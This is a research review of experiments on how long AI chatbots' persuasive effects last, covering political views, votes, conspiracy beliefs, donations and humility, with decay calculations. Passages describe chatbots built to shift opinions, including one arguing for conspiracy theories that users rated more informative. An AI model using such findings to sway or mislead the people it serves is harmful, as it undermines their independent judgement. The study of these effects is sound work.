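An effect may be larger at follow-up than at first, which psychologists call a sleeper effect. The classic explanation is that people discount a message because they distrust its source, then forget the source but remember the argument. Someone who dismisses a chatbot's argument because "it's only a machine" could come round to it weeks later, after forgetting where she heard it.

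If the persuaded group is 1 point ahead of the control group immediately and 5 points ahead after a month, the effect has grown by 4 points. A retained share of 500% would be a poor way to describe this. A persistence regression could miss the growth altogether, because it tests for later change among people who changed at once. In a mediation analysis, the growth would appear as a direct effect. Neither direct effect in the Kirk follow-up was significant, so that study found no sign of a sleeper effect, though it could easily have missed a small one.

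Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, report standardized effects on moral judgements that were larger about two weeks after the conversations than immediately after them. In the experiment, 53 people rated how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. They discussed four of the acts with a chatbot that tried to change their judgement and four with a neutral one, and 47 of them rated the acts again at the two-week follow-up.

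However, the ratings themselves did not differ significantly between the two occasions. On the researchers' index of persuasion, the persuasive chatbot's score rose from 0.087 to 0.158, but the neutral chatbot's also rose, from −0.020 to 0.030. The gap between them widened only from 0.107 to 0.128, far too little to establish growth with 47 people. The experiment is better evidence that the shift lasted two weeks than that it grew, and Teng and colleagues say longer studies are needed to show whether such changes persist, strengthen or fade.

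## Political views measured again after weeks or months

Only a few experiments have measured people's political views again after a chatbot tried to change them, with delays ranging from one week to ten months. The study with the shortest delay found almost no remaining effect, though it would have found the largest remaining effect if effects faded in the same way everywhere.

### One week after talking to GPT-4o

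The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), OpenAI's safety report on the model, includes a persuasion test of the voice version. More than 3,800 people from American states with safe Senate races took part. Some talked with GPT-4o or another person, while others listened to an audio clip from one or the other. OpenAI measured the effect on their hypothetical party preferences.

GPT-4o's conversations had 65% of the persuasive effect of human conversations, and its clips had 78% of the effect of human clips. OpenAI evidently found very little effect left a week later, putting it at 0.8% for the AI conversations and −0.72% for the AI clips. The system card doesn't explain what these are percentages of, how large the immediate effect was, or how many people returned, so readers can't calculate what share of the effect lasted.

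A debriefing can't explain the loss, because OpenAI debriefed participants and played them clips supporting the other side only after the follow-up. The model's age can't explain it either, because a text version of GPT-4o from the same month kept more than a third of its effect in the one-month follow-up described below. But that chatbot argued about single policies, which many people have hardly thought about. Most Americans have preferred one party for years and hear reasons every week to keep doing so, which may quickly undo the effect of one short conversation.

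OpenAI introduced the follow-up only for the voice test, so it published no figure on how long persuasion by the text version lasts, even though it had rated that version slightly riskier. It based that rating on tests in which AI articles and chatbots beat professional human writing in three of twelve comparisons.

### Less confidence after two or three weeks

In *AI Undermines Political Conviction More than It Reinforces It*, Sevi and Mekik studied how sure people are of their views. Participants each had three rounds of conversation with GPT-4 about a subject such as housing, immigration or the economy. The chatbot was randomly assigned to reinforce the person's view, challenge it or stay neutral. Sevi and Mekik measured confidence right afterward and again 10 to 21 days later. Their nationally representative sample included 1,293 adults who took part in both surveys.

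The chatbot lowered people's confidence by about 4 percentage points on average, and the drop persisted. It raised confidence less reliably. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, a preprint on what appears to be the same experiment, gives a sample of 1,968 and reports no strengthening. Its control group had a non-political conversation with GPT-4. If 1,968 people took the first survey and 1,293 of them came back, about 66% returned.

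A person can lose confidence in her position without changing it. She might still rate her support for rent controls at 80 out of 100 but feel 70% sure of it instead of 74%. Being less sure may make her easier to persuade later, but the experiment doesn't test this.

An effect can shrink considerably and still be described as having "persisted." The word applies to an effect that falls from 4 points to 2, if researchers can still distinguish it from zero, as well as to one that stays at 4. The finding therefore rules out rapid, complete fading but doesn't show how much of the effect remained.

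The lack of strengthening may be due to the limits of the confidence scale. A participant who starts out 90% sure can gain only 10 points but can lose 90, so a chatbot that argued equally well in both directions could still lower confidence more than it raised it.

### One month after a conversation or a message

Hackenburg and colleagues followed up the first of their three 2025 British experiments after one month. Participants had two conversations, the first about one of ten policies and the second about an issue from a much longer list. The estimates below compare people who talked with GPT-4o, or read its 200-word message, with the control group, and include only those who answered both times.

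| | Immediate effect | Effect after one month | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, first conversation | 8.80 pp | 3.17 pp | 36% |
| GPT-4o, second conversation | 8.99 pp | 3.75 pp | 42% |
| One message from GPT-4o | 6.05 pp | 3.00 pp | 50% |

The delayed effects are clearly above zero. If the immediate effects are treated as exact, the 95% intervals for the retained share are about 24% to 48% for the first conversation and 32% to 51% for the second. The finding is more credible because two different sets of issues gave similar results.

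Right after the session, talking with GPT-4o had shifted people's views 2.75 points more than reading a single message from it. A month later, the gap was 0.17 points. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this change directly and estimated that the gap had shrunk by 2.84 points, with an interval from 0.47 to 5.21. The gap almost certainly narrowed, but the estimate for the message is imprecise, so conversation could still have been ahead by nearly 2 points at follow-up.

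If the lead really did vanish, the extra persuasion from a nine-minute conversation lasted less than a month, while half the effect of a message people could read in a minute remained.

Two features of the session may have affected how long the changes in people's views lasted. Before they left, participants read a debriefing that explained that the AI had tried to persuade them and encouraged them to reflect on any change in their views, which may have led some to change back. But the researchers had also shown them their ratings from before and after the conversation and asked them to explain the difference in writing, and having to defend a new opinion might help it last.

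The estimates for GPT-4o also average over all eight of its persuasion strategies, so they can't show whether a strategy that did badly at first, such as deep canvassing, has a longer-lasting effect than presenting many facts.

### Harris and Trump voters after a month

Lin and colleagues contacted participants in their American election experiment again more than a month after a chatbot had argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, and about 84% returned. Vargiu and Nai (2025) report in their commentary, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, that the conversations initially moved candidate preference by around 2 to 3 points out of 100 and that roughly a third of this effect persisted. They take this as evidence that the first shifts were not volatile.

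The one-third figure comes from the persistence regression, which gave a coefficient of 0.34 for candidate preference (interval 0.23 to 0.44). The coefficient fell to 0.25 when Lin and colleagues assumed that everyone who missed the follow-up survey had gone back to their original view. As the previous section explained, careless answers alone can produce a coefficient as high as 0.34, so this result is weak evidence of persistence.

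In the randomized comparison, 26% of the effect remained, and the difference between the groups was no longer statistically significant. The experiment may have been too small to detect an effect of that size, since a quarter of a 2- or 3-point effect is well under 1 point. The result is compatible with a third of the effect lasting or with none of it lasting.

Lin and colleagues also asked what participants would do if the election were held that day. The figures below show how much more often people chose a candidate when their chatbot had argued for that candidate rather than the other, with 95% intervals in brackets.

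| | Right after | More than a month later |
|---|---|---|
| Would vote for Harris | 3.06 pp (1.75 to 4.37) | 2.97 pp (0.44 to 5.50) |
| Would vote for Trump | 2.22 pp (1.01 to 3.42) | 0.04 pp (−2.55 to 2.64) |

Both rows compare the same two groups of people, so they can't show whether only the case for Harris lasted. At follow-up, the group with the pro-Harris chatbot had about 3 percentage points more Harris voters than the group with the pro-Trump chatbot, and almost the same share of Trump voters. The pro-Harris chatbot may have won over people who would otherwise have been undecided, or the pro-Trump chatbot may have put some people off Harris without winning them for Trump. Only a comparison with a group that had talked about something neutral could show which happened.

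The Harris result is also fragile. Lin and colleagues had not planned these analyses of vote choice in advance, and the result is borderline after adjustment for the number of tests (q = 0.050).

The persistence regression gives different results again, with coefficients of 0.50 for voting for Harris and 0.63 for voting for Trump. It suggests that the effect on voting for Trump lasted better, yet the randomized groups no longer differed at all on that outcome. The randomized comparison is imprecise, but it deserves more trust here.

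A follow-up in Canada would have had a better chance of detecting a lasting effect. Right after the conversations there, the same kind of comparison gave differences of 8.43 points for Mark Carney and 9.81 for Pierre Poilievre. If only a quarter of each effect had lasted, it would still have been more than 2 points.

### AI against laypeople, debaters and canvassers

Hackenburg and colleagues ran the longest follow-up in their 2026 experiments comparing AI with human persuaders. Three of the four experiments measured attitudes to ten British policies, in 16,088 conversations with 4,055 participants. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, and nobody told participants whether they were talking to a person or a machine. The AI was one of several leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, instructed to persuade by giving information. The control group had a non-political chat.

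| Human persuaders | Preparation | Immediate effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | none | 4.7 pp | 8.2 pp |
| 87 laypeople chosen in a tournament | 3 hours of live practice | 7.2 pp | 5.6 pp |
| 56 elite debaters | about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 pp | 4.6 pp |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | about 8 more hours, with the AI | 9.7 pp | 4.1 pp |
| 19 professional canvassers | a week with the issues | 6.9 pp | 5.9 pp |

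The study encouraged its human persuaders to do well. The researchers selected laypeople through a four-round tournament with 1,154 entrants, inviting roughly the top tenth. The debaters, who included four world champions, voted on which policies to argue for. The canvassers came from a fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations. The best persuaders across these three groups won prizes of up to £1,000.

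Averages could hide a few people who were more persuasive than the AI, so Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated an effect for each layperson and debater. The largest was 9.9 points, for a debater after coaching, 4 points below the AI's effect.

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI, see how much each earlier conversation had persuaded the other person, and read what the AI would have written in their place. Afterward they wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more checkable claims. Their persuasive effect rose by only 1 point, which could be due to chance.

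What did close the gap was slowing the AI down. Normally it answered in under a second with about 294 words, while the debaters had taken about 95 seconds to write 54. In one condition, the researchers made it wait about 92 seconds and aim for the debaters' length. Because models follow instructions about length only loosely, the researchers reset the target every day:

next target = (debaters' average − share of sample collected × AI's average so far) ÷ (1 − share of sample collected)

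For example, if the debaters' average is 51 words and the AI has averaged 57 over the first half of the sample, the next target is (51 − 0.5 × 57) ÷ 0.5, or 45 words. If the AI averages 45 words over the second half, its overall average will be 51.

Under these limits, the AI did as well as the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6). The researchers conclude that AI's advantage comes from the volume of information it can deliver. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of checkable claims accounted for 89% of the variation in their effects, and the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%.

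This is strong evidence that volume matters, but the number of claims can't be the whole explanation. The restricted AI still made about 12 claims per conversation. The increase reported for the coached debaters implies that they made only four or five, yet they were just as persuasive. In the researchers' analysis of all the conversations, humans were 1.4 points more persuasive than AI when they made the same number of claims, though the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07). The debaters may have chosen better claims.

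### Five to ten months later

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues invited everyone back. In the three experiments on attitudes, 2,782 people (about 69%) answered again. The delay was typically ten months for the first two experiments and five for the third, which had tested the canvassers. The table shows the results for the conversations that people rated again, with all the human persuaders combined.

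| | Right after | 5 to 10 months later | 95% interval | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 pp | 1.9 pp | 0.4 to 3.3 | 14% |
| Human persuaders | 7.3 pp | 0.4 pp | −1.1 to 1.9 | 5% |
| AI's lead | 5.6 pp | 1.5 pp | 0.5 to 2.4 | 27% |

Months later, AI was still more persuasive than people, by 1.5 points. But its effect had fallen by about six-sevenths, from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the people's effect was no longer detectable. For a campaign deciding whether to hire canvassers or run a chatbot, the lead matters most. Anyone estimating how far a single conversation could shift public opinion by the next election should start from the 1.9 points that remained.

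The researchers can estimate the AI's lead over people more precisely than either effect alone. They calculate each effect by subtracting the average of a fairly small control group, which adds random error. Comparing AI with people directly avoids that error because it doesn't use the control group.

AI retained 14% of its immediate effect and human persuaders retained 5%, but this difference doesn't establish that persuasion by AI lasts longer. The AI's interval runs from 0.4 to 3.3 points, or about 3% to 26% of its immediate effect of 12.9 points. The human persuaders' interval runs up to 1.9 points, or 26% of their immediate effect. Because these ranges overlap so much, Hackenburg and colleagues conclude only that AI retained at least as large a share as people did.

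Even this is informative, because it is the opposite of what the theory that careful thought makes persuasion last would predict. The AI's long, fast messages may have left people little time to think of objections, so under that theory its effect should have faded faster than the debaters'. A separate estimate for the AI that wrote at human speed would allow a better test, because researchers could compare slow and fast versions of the same persuader.

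The researchers also argue that an effect lasting for months can't merely reflect participants telling them what they wanted to hear. That is convincing for the 1.9 points that remained, but some of the 11 points that disappeared may have been politeness rather than a change of mind.

The researchers had not preregistered the follow-up, and nearly a third of the participants didn't take part in it. However, return rates were about the same for AI and human persuaders, and AI's lead remained after the researchers adjusted for who was missing. Another limitation is that participants had averaged about four conversations, mostly on different issues, so they were unusually practised at being argued with.

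The fourth experiment tested donations. Participants who talked with an AI about Save the Children gave 21.3 percentage points more of their £1 bonus than the control group. Those who talked with canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity gave 6.6 points more. Neither effect was detectable when participants received a new £1 about four and a half months later.

The AI's lead over canvassers was then 1.4 points, with an interval from −2.2 to 5.0, down from 14.7 points on the day. Up to about a third of the original lead could therefore have remained without the study detecting it. People who have already given to a charity may also feel that they have done their share. If so, their next gift would be a poor measure of whether they still find the arguments convincing.

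### Fast at first, then slowly

The one-month and ten-month results make it possible to test a simple model of forgetting, in which an effect loses the same percentage every month. After one month, 36% to 42% of the effect was left in the British experiment of 2025. If the same thing happened every month, the share left after ten months would be:

0.36¹⁰ = 0.004% and 0.42¹⁰ = 0.017%

An effect of 12.9 points would shrink to about 0.002 points at most, which no survey could detect. Even after five months, the shortest typical delay in the 2026 follow-up, only 0.6% to 1.3% of the effect would remain. Hackenburg and colleagues found that about 14% remained, and the lower bound of their interval is 3%.

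No constant rate of decay fits both the one-month and ten-month results. For 14% of the effect to remain after ten months at a constant rate, people would have to keep 82% of it each month (0.82¹⁰ ≈ 0.14), but the 2025 follow-up found only about half that much left after one month.

A loss that is fast at first and then slower does fit. The table compares four patterns, using 39% as the midpoint of the one-month range.

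| Pattern | 1 month | 3 months | 5 months | 10 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps 39% every month | 39% | 6% | 0.9% | 0.008% |
| Keeps 82% every month | 82% | 55% | 37% | 14% |
| Loses 61% in the first month, then 11% a month | 39% | 31% | 25% | 14% |
| 14% never fades, and the rest shrinks by 71% a month | 39% | 16% | 14% | 14% |

The last two patterns both match the measurements at one month and ten months, but they differ in between. If a conversation moved people 12.9 points in August, about 4 points would remain in November under the third pattern and about 2 under the fourth. A follow-up at two or three months would be the best way to tell them apart.

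This comparison assumes that the two studies measured the same process, which is doubtful. The 2025 follow-up tested GPT-4o, while the 2026 experiments used mostly newer models with a larger initial effect, and covered ten policies that champion debaters expected to argue well. The 2026 result also averages people surveyed at five and ten months, so it can't be placed at a single point on a curve. The effect of the 2026 conversations may have faded steadily, with 82% left after a month. Nobody surveyed those participants at one month, so the data can't rule this out. But in the study by Lin and colleagues, 26% of the effect remained after a little over a month, which makes a fast early loss more likely.

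The effects that fade quickly may also differ from those that last. In the first weeks, people probably forget most of the figures the chatbot gave them, and any politeness towards the researchers wears off. But a single argument may have permanently changed a few people's minds. The fourth pattern in the table would then be close to the truth, though the published averages can't show how many people account for the remaining effect.

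### Television advertisements and doorstep conversations

The effects of political advertising can also fade quickly. In the best-known experiment on it, the Texas governor's 2006 re-election team let researchers randomize when and how heavily his television advertisements ran in different parts of the state. In 2011 the political scientist Alan Gerber and his colleagues reported that the advertisements strongly affected voting preferences, but that the effects faded within a week or two. By comparison, a chatbot conversation that keeps more than a third of its effect for a month is durable.

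The sizes of the effects are harder to compare. Vargiu and Nai put the realistic effect of political advertising at less than one percentage point of vote choice, while the AI's remaining effect of 1.9 points is on agreement with a policy. Participants in these experiments were also paid for their attention and spent a quarter of an hour typing, whereas a viewer sees an advertisement for thirty seconds.

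The other extreme is a doorstep experiment in South Florida that David Broockman and Joshua Kalla published in 2016. Canvassers talked with voters for about ten minutes about prejudice against transgender people and encouraged them to recall a time when others had judged them for being different. A control group talked about recycling. The conversations about prejudice reduced it for at least three months. Hackenburg and colleagues cite this research as a reason for testing canvassers against AI.

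Their own canvassers typed to strangers about policies such as taxes or immigration, and the combined effect of all the human persuaders was undetectable by the follow-up. The Florida study differed in medium, subject and style of conversation, so the two results don't contradict each other. But a canvasser's doorstep experience doesn't guarantee a lasting effect in a text chat.

Part of the contrast may also come from when the researchers took their first measurement. Broockman and Kalla first surveyed voters about three days after the conversation at the door and compared later results with that survey. If persuasion fades fastest in the first hours and days, they would have missed most of the loss and tracked only the slower decline over three months. The chatbot experiments take their first measurement within minutes, when the effect is at its peak, so they count all of the early loss.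 An experiment that surveyed people right after a chatbot conversation, after three days and after three months would show how much of the difference this explains.

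## Conspiracy beliefs and other attitudes measured again

A month after people talked with a chatbot about politics, most of the change in their views had disappeared. Changes in conspiracy beliefs seem to last longer. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) surveyed believers again ten days and two months after a chatbot had argued against their theory, and found that belief had barely risen again.

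### Three rounds with GPT-4 Turbo

The participants were American adults who believed a conspiracy theory. As in *Just the Facts*, they explained their reasons and rated their confidence in a summary of the theory, and the researchers left out anyone who gave less than 50 out of 100. In the first experiment, a random 60% of the believers then discussed their theory with GPT-4 Turbo. The researchers had given the model each person's reasons and rating and instructed it to change that person's mind. The rest chatted with the model about a neutral topic. Everyone knew they were talking to an AI. The conversations had three rounds and lasted 8.4 minutes on average.

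Of the 1,055 people who answered the opening questions in that experiment, 72% counted as believers. The conversation lowered their confidence by 16.8 points compared with the neutral chat (interval 13.8 to 19.7). Among believers who had it, 27% ended below the midpoint of the scale, so nearly three-quarters still rated their theory at 50 or higher. In the control group, 2% ended below the midpoint.

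A second experiment with 2,286 people addressed two weaknesses of the first. It no longer had participants rate 15 popular theories beforehand, which might have suggested ideas to them, and it prevented them from pasting in answers from their own chatbots. The effect was 12.3 points.

Only the first experiment had follow-ups. Average belief changed by 0.03 points between the end of the conversation and the two-month follow-up (interval −2.24 to 2.31), and the ten-day result was similar. If these beliefs had returned toward their original level as quickly as political views did in the British experiments of 2025, they would have risen by about 10 points.

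That test concerns changes in belief, but calculating how much of the effect lasted requires the gap between the two groups. Costello and colleagues report one such gap, from a cautious analysis that assumed the 14% of participants who missed the follow-up had gone back to their first rating. Under that assumption, the effect was 12.7 points (9.5 to 15.9). If the missing people contribute nothing to it, the effect among the other 86% was about 14.8 points (12.7 ÷ 0.86), which is 88% of the original 16.8. The same calculation gives an interval of roughly 66% to 110%. The estimate is rough, partly because the 16.8 includes people who never came back, but even the lower end is well above the share that lasted a month in the political experiments.

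### The correction and the replications

In 2026 *Science*, which had published the article, issued an expression of concern. According to Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the researchers had found that their published analysis did not screen participants as the article described, and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. They told the journal that the corrected results matched the originals in direction, statistical significance and substantive size.

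In September they added corrected files to the public archive, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. The archive's abstract lists 2,044 believers with complete ratings, compared with 2,190 in the article, and still gives a fall in belief of about 20% that lasted two months. The exact figures above come from the original article, so they may change a little.

Replications by other people are more reassuring than a corrected analysis of the same data. Political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments at Dartmouth College (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*).

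Members of the original team have also repeated the experiment with harder cases. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, tested 1,802 Republicans who believed that fraud had tainted the 2020 election. A tailored dialogue reduced their confidence in that claim more than either a neutral conversation or a plain statement that it was wrong. Rand's *AI dialogues reduce belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories and antisemitism* summarizes another experiment, in which 1,224 people who endorsed an antisemitic theory either talked with Claude 3.5 Sonnet or joined one of two control groups. The dialogue substantially weakened the belief, and participants who had started with an unfavourable opinion of Jews came to view them more favourably.

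The effect doesn't depend on people knowing the arguments come from a machine. In *AI reduces conspiracy beliefs even when presented as a human expert*, 955 people talked to the same kind of chatbot, introduced at random as either an AI or a human expert, and the label made no significant difference. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* reports that belief fell by about 12 points for conspiracy theories and 6 for other unfounded beliefs.

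The immediate fall in conspiracy belief is well established, but much less evidence supports the two-month result. The Anti-Defamation League, which supported the antisemitism experiment, calls that reduction durable in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, but "durable" doesn't show how much of the reduction remained. The follow-ups after the Trump and Kirk shootings can't supply that figure because they concerned later events.

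### Two weeks after a lesson in humility

Mahjabin and Baten (2026), in *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue*, tried to change people's intellectual humility, which psychologists usually treat as a stable trait. Intellectual humility means recognising that your own beliefs may be wrong. Much of the earlier research used brief exercises or dealt with a single issue, and the effects typically faded or didn't extend beyond the issue or situation studied.

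In their experiment, 400 people talked with a language model about humility or had an unrelated conversation of the same length. The model explained humility, had participants apply it to everyday situations, and asked them to come up with their own. Participants rated their own humility on a seven-point scale before the conversation, right after it and 14 days later.

The conversation raised humility by 0.187 points compared with the control group, and the difference was again 0.187 two weeks later. Mahjabin and Baten report a retained share of 102%. This share is imprecise because the immediate effect was small. The interval for the change between the two measurements runs from −0.092 to 0.091 points, so the effect could have shrunk or grown by almost half.

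The outcome is also self-reported. Someone who has just learned in a conversation why good thinkers admit their mistakes knows which answers look good, and may still know two weeks later. People kept describing themselves as humbler, but the experiment doesn't show that they became more willing to revise a belief.

### Refugees and political opponents

Bashardoust, Bykanova and colleagues (2026), in *Interactions with large language models increase support for refugees*, found a less durable effect. In their first British experiment, with 554 people, a role-play that put participants in a refugee's place raised willingness to support refugees by 9.7 percentage points more than a neutral chat did. An empathy exercise added 3.6 points. A chatbot that corrected misconceptions with facts added 1.1 points, which could be due to chance. In Kenya, the role-play added 12.6 points and the factual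 corrections added 6.9 points.

A third experiment, again with 554 people in Britain, included a two-week follow-up. The effects were in the same direction but weaker and not statistically significant (p = 0.070), and the researchers suggest that lasting change may need repeated conversations. Dividing this result by the first experiment's 9.7 points would not show what share of the effect lasted, because the two experiments had different participants and designs. Some of the effect may have lasted, but this result is only weak evidence that it did.

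Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, studied hostility between political camps. They had 527 Americans argue about issues such as postal voting in two sessions 14 days apart. Most argued with a chatbot, while 58 wrote an essay alone. The researchers randomly assigned each person to defend either their own view or the opposite one.

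Right after the first session, people who had defended their own view against the chatbot had become less hostile to the other side than people who had played devil's advocate (a difference of 0.21 SD). The devil's advocates' scores for seeing things from other people's point of view did not rise significantly during the first session, but they rose by 0.58 points between the two sessions.

This looks like a sleeper effect, but the evidence is weak. Zhu and colleagues had not planned the analysis in advance, and they looked at several periods and groups. The comparison group of essay writers had only 10 people. Over the whole study, the devil's advocates' scores did not change significantly. And the late rise was in empathy, which is not the same as reduced hostility.

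### Vaccination and other health decisions

Bashardoust and colleagues cite experiments in which chatbots raised people's intentions to get vaccinated and improved attitudes to COVID-19 vaccines. Research on chatbots and vaccine hesitancy has mostly measured such short-term changes. These measures are a poor substitute for vaccination records, because people who intend to get vaccinated still have to book an appointment and turn up. The petition experiments described earlier also suggest caution, because the chatbots that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most people to act.

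### The length of the delay

Effects that researchers measure sooner should look more durable. Across the experiments, however, the delay explains little:

| What the chatbot tried to change | Delay | Share of the immediate effect left |
|---|---|---|
| Party preference (OpenAI) | 1 week | almost none |
| Intellectual humility (Mahjabin and Baten) | 2 weeks | 102% |
| Views on policies (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025) | 1 month | 36% to 42% |
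| Candidate preference (Lin and colleagues) | just over 1 month | 26% |
| Misconceptions about psychology (Corbett and Tangen) | 2 months | 57% |
| Conspiracy theories (Costello and colleagues) | 2 months | roughly 88% |
| Views on policies (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) | 5 to 10 months | 14% |

The humility effect might have faded by the second month. But the conspiracy believers kept about twice the share of the initial persuasive effect that participants in the 2025 British experiment did, even though they were measured again after twice as long.

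### Facts that settle a question

Evidence can refute a conspiracy theory more easily than a political opinion, and the change in belief may last for the same reason. No single fact can settle whether taxes should rise, for example. But suppose a man believes that explosives brought down the World Trade Center because burning jet fuel can't melt steel. If he learns that steel loses much of its strength long before it melts, he loses that reason for his belief and may never go back to it.

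Researchers have directly tested how much facts matter, but only for the immediate effect. In *Just the Facts*, the chatbot lost most of its influence when it could not use evidence or reasoned argument. The election chatbots of Lin and colleagues also lost more than half of their persuasive power without facts and evidence, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions*. Most of their effect still faded, so the use of facts can't be what makes a change last. Whether a change lasts may depend on whether the facts settle the question. The British refugee result fits this, since correcting people's misconceptions hardly changed how much help they thought refugees should get.

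The misconceptions experiment fits this pattern less well, because the chatbot's effect fell to 57% of its original size in two months even though psychologists have answered the questions it covered. Much of that loss came from changes in the control group, but belief in the chatbot group also rose by 6 points, a larger rise than any within Costello and colleagues' interval for conspiracy theories.

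A chatbot can change a belief at first whether or not what it argues is true. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued either for or against it. Both versions changed belief substantially, and the researchers found no consistent advantage for arguing against the theory, although doing so produced more of the very large changes. Participants rated the model that promoted the theory as more informative and more collaborative than the model that argued against it, so a test based on those ratings would have favoured the chatbot that misled people.

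If true beliefs last because they survive later checking, the misleading chatbot's effect should fade faster. Testing that would mean leaving people misinformed for weeks. A correction reversed the misleading chatbot's effect, so a later survey could not measure how long it would otherwise have lasted.

### What people hear afterwards

In OpenAI's test, party preference recovered within a week, possibly because a voter who warms to the other party's candidate hears reasons to change back every day. By contrast, someone who gives up a conspiracy theory about the moon landings may not hear another argument for it for months. No study appears to have tested this explanation by randomly exposing people to opposing messages after the conversation.

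Some conspiracy theories do have active supporters, which allows a partial test of whether repeated exposure restores beliefs. If it does, belief in these theories should have recovered more than belief in theories that hardly anyone talks about. In the 2024 experiments, belief in theories about election fraud had fallen by 10.6 points right after the conversation, and belief in theories about COVID-19 by 11.8. The follow-up sample is too small to show whether these beliefs recovered more than others. The corrected data for the first experiment cover 748 people, and even if they were divided evenly among the dozen main types of theory, each type would have only about 62, including the control group.

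### Thinking harder about the arguments

According to the elaboration likelihood model, people who think hard about an argument stay persuaded for longer. Conspiracy believers had to write down their evidence and then read the chatbot's rebuttal, which probably took more thought than reading a case for a policy. The humility lesson also took effort. But neither experiment included an easier version with its own follow-up, so neither shows that effort made the change last.

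Two experiments come closer to testing the theory directly. Zhu and colleagues randomly assigned people to the harder task of arguing against themselves, and found only the fragile late rise in empathy. In the 2025 British experiment, people who read one message kept a larger share of the immediate effect than people who talked with GPT-4o. A conversation should provoke more thought than a short text, so this result counts against the theory, unless the chatbot supplied so many arguments that people thought less for themselves.

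### Strong believers

Costello and colleagues studied only people who already believed a conspiracy theory, so their belief had more room to fall. Selecting believers raises the immediate effect but does not necessarily change the retained share. Suppose a conversation lowers belief by 16 points among believers and not at all among others, and the whole change lasts. The average effect, both immediately and at follow-up, would be 16 points in a sample of believers and 8 points in a sample that is half believers. The retained share would be 100% in both samples.

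Selection could matter if strong believers keep a change of mind longer than other people. The available results concern how far strong believers move at first, and those results conflict. In the election experiments, the strongest deniers moved furthest. In the 2024 experiments, people who called their theory extremely important to their worldview moved less than others, by 5.8 points. The misconceptions experiment also weakens this explanation, because its researchers chose the misconception each person believed most strongly and the effect still shrank.

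### Different questions and scales

The conspiracy believers rated a statement that often included their own evidence. A participant might lower their rating because one detail had turned out to be wrong, while still believing the rest. They would have little reason to raise it again later, so a narrow concession could look like a lasting change of mind. *Just the Facts* tested this by having some participants rate a version of the statement without their evidence. The immediate effect still appeared, which makes this explanation less likely, but the test did not measure whether the effect lasted.

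Reporting effects in standard deviations makes the conspiracy results look larger relative to the political ones. The 16.8-point effect in the first experiment equals 1.15 SD, which implies a standard deviation of about 15 points, probably because the analysis included only people who started in the upper half of the scale. If the standard deviation had been 25 points, the same fall would have been 0.67 SD. The choice of unit doesn't affect the share of the effect retained, as long as researchers use the same unit for both measurements.

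## Repeated conversations and ordinary use over weeks

Nearly all the follow-ups described so far came after a single session with a persuasive chatbot, but someone who uses an AI assistant every day has hundreds of conversations with it in a year. The assistant's influence could build up over that time, as the user comes to trust it and hears the same argument again. It could also stay very small, because most of those conversations are about recipes, emails or homework.

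### Receiving a message and accepting it

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, divide persuasion into two steps, an idea they take from the political scientist John Zaller. A person first has to receive a message and can then accept or reject it. In a formula:

average effect on everyone targeted = share who receive the message × average effect on those who receive it

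If a chatbot moves the people who talk with it by 10 percentage points, but only one person in a hundred agrees to talk, the average effect across everyone asked is 0.1 percentage points. Researchers who pay participants to have the conversation measure only how much it moves them, not how many people would agree to it without pay.

In an experiment by Chen and colleagues with 5,198 people, Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued that illegal immigrants should qualify for the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. Support for the policy rose by about 13 percentage points right afterward and was still about 5 points higher five weeks later. A three-minute video of a teacher making the same case worked equally well. In a second experiment, on three issues, a newer version of Claude did no better than real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds.

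The researchers then bought advertisements on Meta's social networks that invited people to chat with the bot. Of the 8,253 people who saw a set of ads offering $1 for a conversation, 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two messages. Based on the cost of finding people through ads and in other ways, the researchers estimate that a chatbot costs $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for video advertising.

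The estimate depends heavily on the assumption that the chatbot would keep its full effect outside a survey while the video would keep only 1%. Chen and colleagues had asked 12 experts how much of the video's effect would survive, and 1% was the lowest answer. The median was 14%, which would bring the video's cost down to about $7 per persuaded voter, less than the chatbot's. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they may have overstated what the chatbot would achieve, and they stress that advertising is far easier to expand. Meta users who did talk with the bot also engaged with it less than paid survey participants did.

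Many people already talk to an AI assistant without an advertisement prompting them, but seldom about politics. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) covers 250,000 American conversations with Claude from one week in September. About 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues, 0.51% were about elections or voting, and 0.01% included a request for advice on whom or what to vote for. The shares rose as the vote approached. On Election Day, about 10% of conversations touched on politics and more than 5% were about elections or voting, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026).

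These are shares of conversations, not of people. Someone who has ten conversations a week and brings up elections at the average September rate would do so about once every 20 weeks. At the Election Day rate, they would do so once every two weeks. Real users differ widely in how often they bring up elections, and a few enthusiasts probably account for many of the political conversations.

### An assistant with a hidden instruction

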